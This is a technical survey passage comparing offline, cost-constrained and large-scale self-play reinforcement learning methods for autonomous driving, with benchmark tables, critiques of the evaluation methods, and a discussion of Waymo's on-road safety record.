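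### Cloning and conservative Q-learning on Waymo recordings

*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared cloning with conservative Q-learning on about 200,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The strongest cloned policy used a transformer, a network that can relate every vehicle and lane in the scene to every other. The conservative Q-learning policy used the same type of network and the same data. Its reward favoured progress along the route and penalised discomfort and a time to collision of less than 2.5 seconds with a vehicle ahead.

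Each policy then drove 1,000 unseen scenes in closed loop in the Waymax simulator.

| Policy | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, structured network | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning, transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

With the same type of network, conservative Q-learning succeeded about three times as often as cloning and had less than a seventh as many collisions. Guillen-Perez attributes the improvement to its ability to recover from small errors. In one scene with dense traffic, the cloned policy ended up driving in circles, while the conservative policy made steady progress.

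However, at least 41% of the conservative policy's runs failed without ending in a collision or off the road, so its low collision rate may come partly from failing to make progress. Both policies also received ten points along the path the human driver went on to take. A navigation system can supply a route, but not the exact path a good driver would choose around obstacles.

The cloned policy was also a weak baseline. In Waymo's 2022 study of imitation with a safety reward, plain cloning crashed or left the road in 3.64% of ordinary ten-second segments, compared with about 32% of scenes here. The two tests differ in scenes and scoring, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better cloning would have removed much of the advantage. The comparison also gives only one figure per policy and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

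### Familiar manoeuvres in unfamiliar traffic

Most offline methods check whether the ego vehicle's own action resembles the recordings, which can miss dangerous combinations of actions. For example, pulling out at a junction is common, and so is another car crossing without slowing down, but the two rarely happen together. *Beyond Policy Support* presents Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), a method that checks the combination.

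Suppose the recorded driver followed path e while the other vehicles followed paths o, and the policy proposes a new path e′. ICDP measures how much less common the new combination is:

log [p(e, o) / p(e′, o)] = log [p(e) / p(e′)] + log [p(o | e) / p(o | e′)]

All the probabilities are for the same starting scene. The first term on the right, the ego part, measures how unusual the new path is by itself. The second, the interaction part, measures how unusual the other vehicles' movements are, given that path.

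For example, suppose half of recorded drivers in a scene wait and half go. The crossing car keeps its speed in 80% of cases when they wait, but in only 2% when they go. In one recording, the driver waited and the other car kept its speed. If the policy proposes to go, the ego part is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so an ordinary constraint would not rule this out. The interaction part is log(0.8/0.02) = 3.7, which indicates a clear mismatch between the proposed action and the other car's recorded behaviour.

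Estimating such probabilities for whole paths is impractical, so the researchers train two classifiers to tell recorded paths from the policy's proposals. One receives only the ego vehicle's path, and the other also receives the surrounding traffic. Subtracting the ego-only score from the combined score leaves the part due to interaction. They prove that the difference between the recorded path's result and the proposed path's result equals the interaction part exactly, but only if both classifiers are optimal and every proposal is possible under the recorded data.

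Training then maximises a pessimistic estimate of return from five critics. It also penalises departures in the ego part and the interaction part, and includes a term for cloning. The data were about 745,000 short stretches of driving from nuPlan. About 12,000 were synthetic recoveries, in which the researchers shifted the car off its recorded path and steered it back within two seconds.

The researchers compared ICDP with cloning and with offline reinforcement learning without the interaction constraint, using the same network design and data. The table gives nuPlan closed-loop scores out of 100, with standard deviations.

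| Test set and traffic | Cloning | Plain offline learning | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 89.4 ± 1.7 | 91.3 ± 1.9 |
| Val14, reactive | 82.4 ± 1.1 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 2.0 |
| Test14-Random, replayed | 91.98 ± 0.62 | 90.74 ± 0.70 | 93.33 ± 0.85 |
| Test14-Random, reactive | 82.71 ± 0.53 | 83.02 ± 1.08 | 86.34 ± 1.18 |
| Test14-Hard, replayed | 78.42 ± 0.69 | 78.75 ± 0.75 | 78.34 ± 1.03 |
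| Test14-Hard, reactive | 68.21 ± 0.95 | 70.07 ± 1.08 | 72.87 ± 2.01 |

ICDP had the highest average in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Test14-Hard with replayed traffic, the three methods were within half a point of each other. Plain offline learning scored below cloning in two of the three replayed tests. So when the cloned policy is already good, adding a reward raises the score by a point or two at most and sometimes lowers it slightly, far less than the threefold improvement in Guillen-Perez's comparison.

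The standard deviations come from ten saved versions of each policy, 2,000 updates apart. They measure how much the score fluctuates late in training, but not how much it would change if the researchers retrained the policy from a different starting point. On Test14-Hard with reactive traffic, ICDP's lead of 2.8 points over plain offline learning is only slightly larger than its own standard deviation of 2.0.

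On InterPlan, a set of difficult interactive scenes, ICDP had the best overall score of the five planners compared, 62.7 against 61.8 for the next best. It scored 51.1 in scenes with jaywalking pedestrians, where the next best scored 43.6. But in scenes where the car has to edge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8, while three other planners scored between 60 and 73. A constraint against unusual combinations might well discourage such manoeuvres, though the researchers didn't test this.

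They also ran ICDP on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, where it followed other vehicles, dealt with overtaking and drove around bends. These qualitative tests show that the policy can control a real truck, but the researchers report no failure rate or comparison with another method.

The constraints described so far limit how far the policy departs from the recordings, but they don't measure harm. Like constraints learned from demonstrations, they can permit tailgating because it is common and discourage an emergency swerve because it is rare. Protection against harm has to come from the reward or from a separate limit on cost.

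### Adding a cost limit

Offline methods with a cost limit have to satisfy two constraints at once:

maximise the expected reward

subject to expected cost ≤ d and D(π, β) ≤ ε

An offline algorithm can train a second critic for cost and adjust a Lagrange multiplier, as in online training, but it has to rely on the critic's estimate of the policy's cost. An online algorithm can measure the actual cost by letting the policy drive. Suppose the limit is 5, the policy's true cost is 6 and the critic's estimate is 4. The multiplier then falls towards zero, and the policy drives as if there were no limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify such estimation errors as the key challenge for methods of this type. A small bias in estimating reward rarely matters much, but underestimating cost makes the policy too risky and overestimating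 it makes the policy too timid.

Four methods deal with the problem in different ways:

- CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) assigns a high cost to actions that are missing from the recordings, and updates its reward estimates only from actions it considers safe. This blocks the dangerous acceleration at the junction, but it would also block a safe manoeuvre that nobody happened to record.
- COptiDICE works with occupancy measures. It learns how much more or less often the new policy would take each recorded action, and reweights the recorded costs accordingly. If dangerous steps make up 10% of the recordings and the new policy would take them half as often, their share falls to 5%.
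- The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent driving and from a requested return and cost. The user can ask for a high return at a cost of 5, and change the limit later without retraining. The request may be impossible, though, and some recordings with a low cost may simply have been lucky.
- FISOR estimates the feasible set from the recordings.

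*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces FISOR, a method designed to avoid violations in every state, not only on average. FISOR estimates the worst future violation from each state. Setting a limit of zero on total cost would not work, because learned estimates of total cost are rarely exactly zero, so large safe areas would look unsafe. FISOR reverses the lopsided loss of in-sample learning so that the safest recorded actions count most. In states estimated to be feasible, the policy clones the safe actions and gives more weight to those with higher reward. In other states, it ignores reward and favours the actions that lead to the smallest violation.

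The estimate of feasibility can be very cautious. In the version that FOCAL shares with FISOR, a safe step scores −1 and a violation scores 25. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state lead to a violation and half are safe. With the lopsided loss at 0.9, the state's value V is the solution of

0.1 × (25 − V) = 0.9 × (V + 1)

which is 1.6. This is above zero, so the method treats the state as infeasible, although half the drivers there found a safe action. The same happens whenever more than about 26% of the actions lead to a violation. The mistake costs progress more than safety, because the policy then focuses on avoiding the violation.

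### Results on MetaDrive

Liu and colleagues created the standard benchmark for these methods, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). It has 38 tasks, nine of them in the MetaDrive simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and three of traffic density. The driving recordings come from policies rather than people. The researchers trained these policies by safe reinforcement learning in the simulator, with various cost limits, and kept 9,000 varied runs. Cost covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding, according to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduces another method, LSPC.

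The table gives averages over the nine driving tasks with a cost limit of 5. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst recorded run and 1 the best, and costs are scaled so that 1 equals the limit. The LSPC and FOCAL results come from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, and the rest come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
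|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.40 | 3.21 | 0 of 9 |
| Lagrangian method (BCQ-Lag) | 0.59 | 7.48 | 0 of 9 |
| COptiDICE | 0.63 | 10.26 | 0 of 9 |
| CDT | 0.25 | 1.45 | 4 of 9 |
| LSPC | 0.59 | 1.22 | 3 of 9 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.24 | 9 of 9 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.25 | 9 of 9 |
| FOCAL | 0.35 | 0.70 | 9 of 9 |

The Lagrangian method and COptiDICE try to limit cost, yet both had a much higher cost than cloning, which ignores it. CPQ met the limit on every task, but its reward was lower than that of the worst recorded run, so the car probably barely drove. Only FISOR and FOCAL met the limit on every task while making reasonable progress. FOCAL drove no better than FISOR, but it chooses actions much faster. On a simulated walking robot, 1,000 steps took 1.4 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 with FISOR. Either would be fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second, if the driving network took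 a similar time.

The ranking depends on the limit. When Liu and colleagues originally averaged over looser limits of 10, 20 and 40, CDT had a reward of 0.42 and an average cost of 0.80, within the limit, while COptiDICE still exceeded it at 2.77. Cloning only the recordings that met the limit gave a cost of 0.58 but a reward of 0.18. Zheng and colleagues found that with some methods, lowering the limit sometimes raised the final cost, which fits the difficulty of estimating cost without driving.

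Tests on tasks outside MetaDrive suggest that two parts of FISOR's design matter. Removing the training for infeasible states raised cost on one navigation task from 0.26 to 4.61 times the limit. Identifying feasible states by total cost instead of the worst violation lowered reward on a simple task with a simulated car from 0.73 to −0.33.

Even FISOR's result is far from safe driving. Its average of 0.25 means a cost of about 1.25 per run, though some of that may come from speeding. The benchmark also measures only average cost per run, so it doesn't test whether FISOR avoids violations in every state, as it aims to. Each task's average covers 60 runs, 20 from each of three trained policies, which is far too few to measure rare crashes.

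### What recordings leave out

DSRL's recordings contain many violations because simulated cars were free to crash. Recordings of people driving contain very few, which leaves little data for methods that learn what is dangerous from recorded costs. If no recorded step has a cost, FISOR scores every step −1. Its estimate of the worst future violation is then −1 in every recorded state, so a near miss gets the same estimate as an empty road.

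Designers can penalise near misses, as Guillen-Perez's reward does using time to collision, but they must then define danger by hand again. They can also add simulated crashes, but then the policy no longer learns from recorded driving alone, and its safety depends on the simulator.

A lucky escape is misleading in a different way. If a driver overtakes before a blind bend and nothing is coming, the recording shows quick progress and zero cost. Liu and colleagues simulated this by relabelling some high-cost runs as having a high reward and a low cost. On the robot navigation tasks, CPQ's reward then dropped sharply and its cost rose. With enough recordings of the same bend, the average cost would include the crashes, but few datasets contain enough serious crashes for that.

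Recordings also show only one outcome for each scene. When a driver waited, the recording doesn't show whether the other car would have braked if the driver had gone. Comparing similar scenes can give the wrong answer. Suppose drivers at a junction pull out only after the other driver waves them through, and the recordings don't include the wave. Every time a driver pulls out, the other car yields. The critic therefore rates pulling out as safe, and a learned traffic model predicts that other cars will yield to any car that pulls out. A policy that pulls out without a wave will then crash whenever the other driver doesn't stop.

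Pessimism about unfamiliar actions doesn't prevent this mistake, since the recordings contain plenty of drivers pulling out. ICDP's interaction part offers some protection because it would penalise pulling out in a recording where the other car kept its speed, which is a rare combination. But the policy still has to recognise such situations from what it observes before acting, and the two situations look the same without the wave.

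Recordings alone can't establish that the finished policy is safe, because a low estimated cost still needs checking in closed loop, with the policy controlling the car. All the results in this section come from simulators, apart from the truck demonstration. Both Zheng and colleagues and *Beyond Policy Support* suggest further online training as a next step, but doing that on the road would bring back the risk that offline learning was meant to avoid.

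## Which approach does best in tests, and what do vehicles on the road use?

The fairest comparisons come from studies that train several methods on the same task and count failures in the same way. Large-scale unconstrained reinforcement learning has since produced some of the highest scores, but results in simulation don't show how a method will perform on real roads.

### Several methods on one task

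In an early comparison, *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran five methods in MetaDrive with doubled traffic: a Lagrangian method, Feasible Actor-Critic, a safety layer, a recovery policy that takes over when estimated risk is high, and their own exact penalty. All five used the same network sizes and underlying algorithm. The researchers found the exact penalty, with one fixed weight of 5, surprisingly effective. The conditions still weren't identical, because the safety layer had a limit of 0.02 on each step, while the others had a limit of 0.1 on a discounted total or its equivalent.

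Li and colleagues, whose safety filter adjusts to the policy's uncertainty, later tested similar methods at a junction in highway-env. The earlier results from their study were for left turns in dense traffic. The table covers ordinary traffic, with the car turning left or right or going straight on. Violations again include breaches of traffic rules as well as collisions.

| Method | Arrived | Frozen | Violation |
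|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% |
| Safety layer | 77.3% | 0.2% | 22.5% |
| Lagrangian method | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% |
| Recovery policy | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| Safety layer with gradient-based corrections | 88.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Adjustable filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The Lagrangian method had about 40% fewer violations than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the car reached its destination no more often, because more runs froze. The safety layer did no better than no protection, which Li and colleagues attribute to its linear approximation of danger. A safety layer had no violations in the original tests by Dalal and colleagues, where the only hazards were walls, so a method's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another.

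Some of the differences in the table may also be due to chance. The standard deviation of the violation rate was 10.7 percentage points for ordinary reinforcement learning and 14.5 for the safety layer, so the table is weak evidence that either has a lower rate than the other. The adjustable filter's lead is clearer, since its standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

Fewer studies compare offline and online learning on the same driving task. Li and colleagues (a different team) tested two offline methods, behaviour cloning and conservative Q-learning, when they introduced MetaDrive in 2021. Both performed worse than the methods that learned online.

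### Large-scale training with simple rewards

Two projects from 2025 suggest that safe driving may not need an explicit cost limit. The reward in *CaRL* is the percentage of the route completed in each step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run and subtracts 1 point. Since the whole route is worth 100 points, a car that crashes halfway loses the 50 it could still have earned. This reward fails the parked-car test of Knox and colleagues, because the crashed car keeps about 49 points while a parked car gets none. The policy still learns to avoid crashes, because finishing the route earns more.

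The reward's simplicity matters most when training uses a lot of data. The researchers compared it with an older reward, from a planner called Roach, that adds up terms for speed, position and heading. When they raised the number of steps in each training batch from 256 to 1,024, the driving score with the older reward fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the car had learned to stand still, which kept its reward for position and heading high. With the simple reward, the score rose from 21 to 38.

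Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, so the researchers could train for 300 million steps in a week on one eight-GPU machine. On 36 difficult CARLA routes, the final policy scored 64, an imitation planner scored 62, and two other reinforcement learning planners scored 22 and 7. A rule-based planner did best, with 73, but it received information from the simulator that a real car wouldn't have, namely which hazard was coming and how it would unfold.

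In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a policy on a much larger scale. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. They built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained the policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, or about 9,500 years, in less than ten days on one eight-GPU machine. The training cost under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 in total.

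The reward covers reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying in the lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms, so some are cautious and a few drive against traffic. A driver can't see the others' weights, so it must cope with a range of driving styles. Training used no human driving data, yet the policy beat the best specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax.

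When the researchers filled the simulator with copies of the policy and set them all to put safety first, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That is over three times as far as American drivers go between police-reported crashes.

These results show that penalties can produce very capable policies when training is long enough and the simulated traffic is varied enough. Neither project trained a constrained method at the same scale, so a cost limit could still be useful.

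### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked together

Gigaflow's policy scored 92 on a CARLA benchmark called Longest6, and CaRL scored 64 on longest6 v2. The CaRL researchers warn that these scores aren't comparable. The second benchmark is much harder, with background traffic driving at up to 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as in the first.

Scores for the same planner also depend on who trained it. In the CaRL researchers' tests, Roach scored 22 with its published settings and 33 with standard settings borrowed from research on Atari games. A team that compares its new method with older ones usually chooses the settings for all of them, and an 11-point difference is enough to change a ranking.

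Benchmarks also define failure differently. CARLA penalises the car even when another vehicle hits it from behind, while nuPlan penalises only collisions classified as the car's fault. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting a vehicle, but nuPlan doesn't penalise it at all. A policy's ranking can therefore differ between benchmarks even if it drives the same way in both.

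Comparing scores across papers is more reasonable when both papers run the same planner on the same scenes and get the same result. *CaRL* and a 2026 study by a different team both report a score of 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, on nuPlan's Val14 scenes with reactive traffic. The gap between CaRL's own score of 90.6 and the 67.2 that the 2026 study reports for a self-play policy therefore probably reflects a real difference on those scenes.

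### Self-play policies among other drivers

That 2026 study, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, tested several kinds of planner against different kinds of simulated traffic, on 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 highly interactive ones from Waymo's recordings. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. The last two columns of the table use the interactive scenes. IDM is the simple car-following formula described earlier, and the cautious traffic consists of learned drivers that keep large gaps.

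| Planner | nuPlan Val14 | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Interactive scenes, IDM traffic | Interactive scenes, cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (PDM-Closed) | 92.1 | 63.9 | 24.1 | 8.4 |
| Imitation (SMART) | – | 48.1 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Self-play | 67.2 | 58.1 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| Rules and self-play combined | 92.5 | 69.1 | 57.1 | 39.1 |

The best approach depends on the test. PDM-Closed does well on nuPlan because following the lane and checking for collisions is enough in most of those scenes. It can't change lanes, so it often fails when it has to find a way through traffic. The self-play policy is more assertive, which helps in interactive scenes but gives it no advantage in routine ones. The combined planner uses the self-play policy only when every rule-based plan would crash, leave the road or make no progress.

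The self-play policy almost never caused a collision when the other cars were copies of itself. Against IDM traffic its collision rate was about ten times higher, and it didn't steadily improve even after 100 billion steps of training. The policy had learned to rely on how its copies behave. Gigaflow's random reward weights are meant to prevent this, and Distelzweig and colleagues call the approach highly effective. Still, Gigaflow's figure of 3 million kilometres comes from traffic controlled entirely by its own policy, so it doesn't predict how often the policy would crash among people.

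*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt by researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia to build a similar system for their own city. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training. They scored between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The better policy hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but it often broke traffic rules.

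Some of the violations came from a loophole in the reward. The simulator penalised the car for crossing a line drawn across its own lane at each red light. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car avoided the line by driving through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the other simulator, also penalises a car that has passed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes.

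The researchers also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. Copies of the policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, and hiding the line changed the outcome only once. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning which car has priority. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

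*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It combines self-play with imitation by adding a reward for driving like a model trained on human recordings.

### How far benchmark collision rates are from road requirements

On nuPlan with reactive traffic, CaRL's collision score was 97.1 out of 100, so at least 2.9% of its 15-second scenes included a collision that counted against it. That is about one every nine minutes. American drivers go about 17,000 hours between police-reported crashes, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

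Gigaflow's results are better but still far from that rate. Its policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five. At eight simulated seconds per scene, that is one avoidable collision every 20 hours, or about every 600 miles at 30 miles per hour. The comparison with police-reported crashes is rough, because the scenes are busier than average driving and many of the collisions may be minor, but the gap is a factor of more than 800.

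Flaws in the benchmarks make it hard to measure much lower collision rates. Gigaflow's policy had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenes, and the researchers attribute nine of them to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as another road user appearing inside the car. If even a perfect driver would collide in almost 1% of scenes, the test can't show whether a policy meets the standard of real roads or is a thousand times worse.

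### Do test scores predict driving?

Open-loop tests are the easiest to run, because the policy never has to drive. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop results. They tested 82 versions of an imitation policy, which differed in network, sensors and length of training, on the Longest6 routes in CARLA.

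Two error measures that an earlier study had recommended correlated with the driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The best existing measure reached about 0.61. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so even this measure left more than 60% of the variation in driving scores unexplained. Aich and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so errors in dangerous moments barely affect the average. The measures also don't reflect whether an error takes the car towards danger, a weakness they share with the imitation losses described earlier.

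Their alternative gives more weight to errors in scenes where the policy's output is more uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty with dropout and multiply each error by a power of the resulting variance. This method raised the correlation to 0.69. Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble instead raised it to 0.80, which still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

The 82 versions are also closely related, and the researchers deliberately weakened some by switching off up to 30% of the network during the test. Telling a damaged policy from a working one is easier than ranking two good ones, so the correlation could be lower among good policies. The real-world tests, which used a small robot indoors and a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, support the general idea, but a plain error measure predicted the driving score better on the plaza.

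Closed-loop tests avoid these problems, but their results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. In one test in the *CaRL* comparison, the car follows the path that the human driver took. This scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions with replayed traffic, where the other cars repeat their recorded movements. It scored only 85.6 with reactive traffic, where a formula controls the other cars, because the human's path couldn't adapt to their new movements. Reactive traffic therefore produces situations that differ from what happened on the road, and the score doesn't show whether they are realistic.

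Most of the planners in these comparisons also receive the positions of other vehicles directly, with little or no sensor error. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) removes part of this advantage by training a policy through self-play on simulated camera images. The simulator gives up some realism for speed, so the policy would still have to adapt to real cameras. The CaRL and Gigaflow researchers both say they have not yet shown that their policies work on a real car.

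### What companies describe

Company descriptions suggest a learned planner and a rule-based check can work together. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it trains its learned planner on difficult encounters through self-play, combined with data from real driving. The planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck selects one.

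This is the kind of safety filter described earlier. The combined planner of Distelzweig and colleagues reverses the order, using rules to propose the plans and a learned policy as the fallback. Both designs also need a last resort, such as braking to a stop, for when no plan passes the checks.

Other companies, such as Mobileye and Waymo, have published parts of their approach, in Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Waymo imitation studies described earlier. The production cars in Ren and colleagues' study also have a planner that proposes several paths at once. But a research paper doesn't establish what a company's cars use, and the Waymo papers date from 2018 and 2022. These examples also omit Tesla, Nvidia and Wayve, so they can't show what is usual across the industry.

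### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company's own analysis of those miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

This is much stronger evidence of safety than any simulated score, because it counts real injuries. It still depends on how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison, since crash rates vary with the type of road and the time of day. It is also weak evidence about deaths. At the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

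A good average can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries, so these failures don't appear in its crash statistics.

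We also can't use the 82% figure to work out which training method is safest, because it reflects the whole system, including the sensors, maps, planner, any safety checks and the choice of where and when to drive. A cautious choice of routes could make up for a mediocre planner, and a perception error could cause a crash even if the planner is good.

To measure the effect of a training method, a company would have to change nothing else and compare crash rates over a very long distance. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash every 2 million miles, and a new training method would prevent a fifth of them. If half the fleet used the new method and each half drove 100 million miles, the expected numbers of crashes would be 40 with the new method and 50 without it. But even if both halves were equally safe, with 50 expected crashes each, their actual counts would differ by ten or more about a third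 of the time. So even 200 million miles of driving might not show whether the new method helped.
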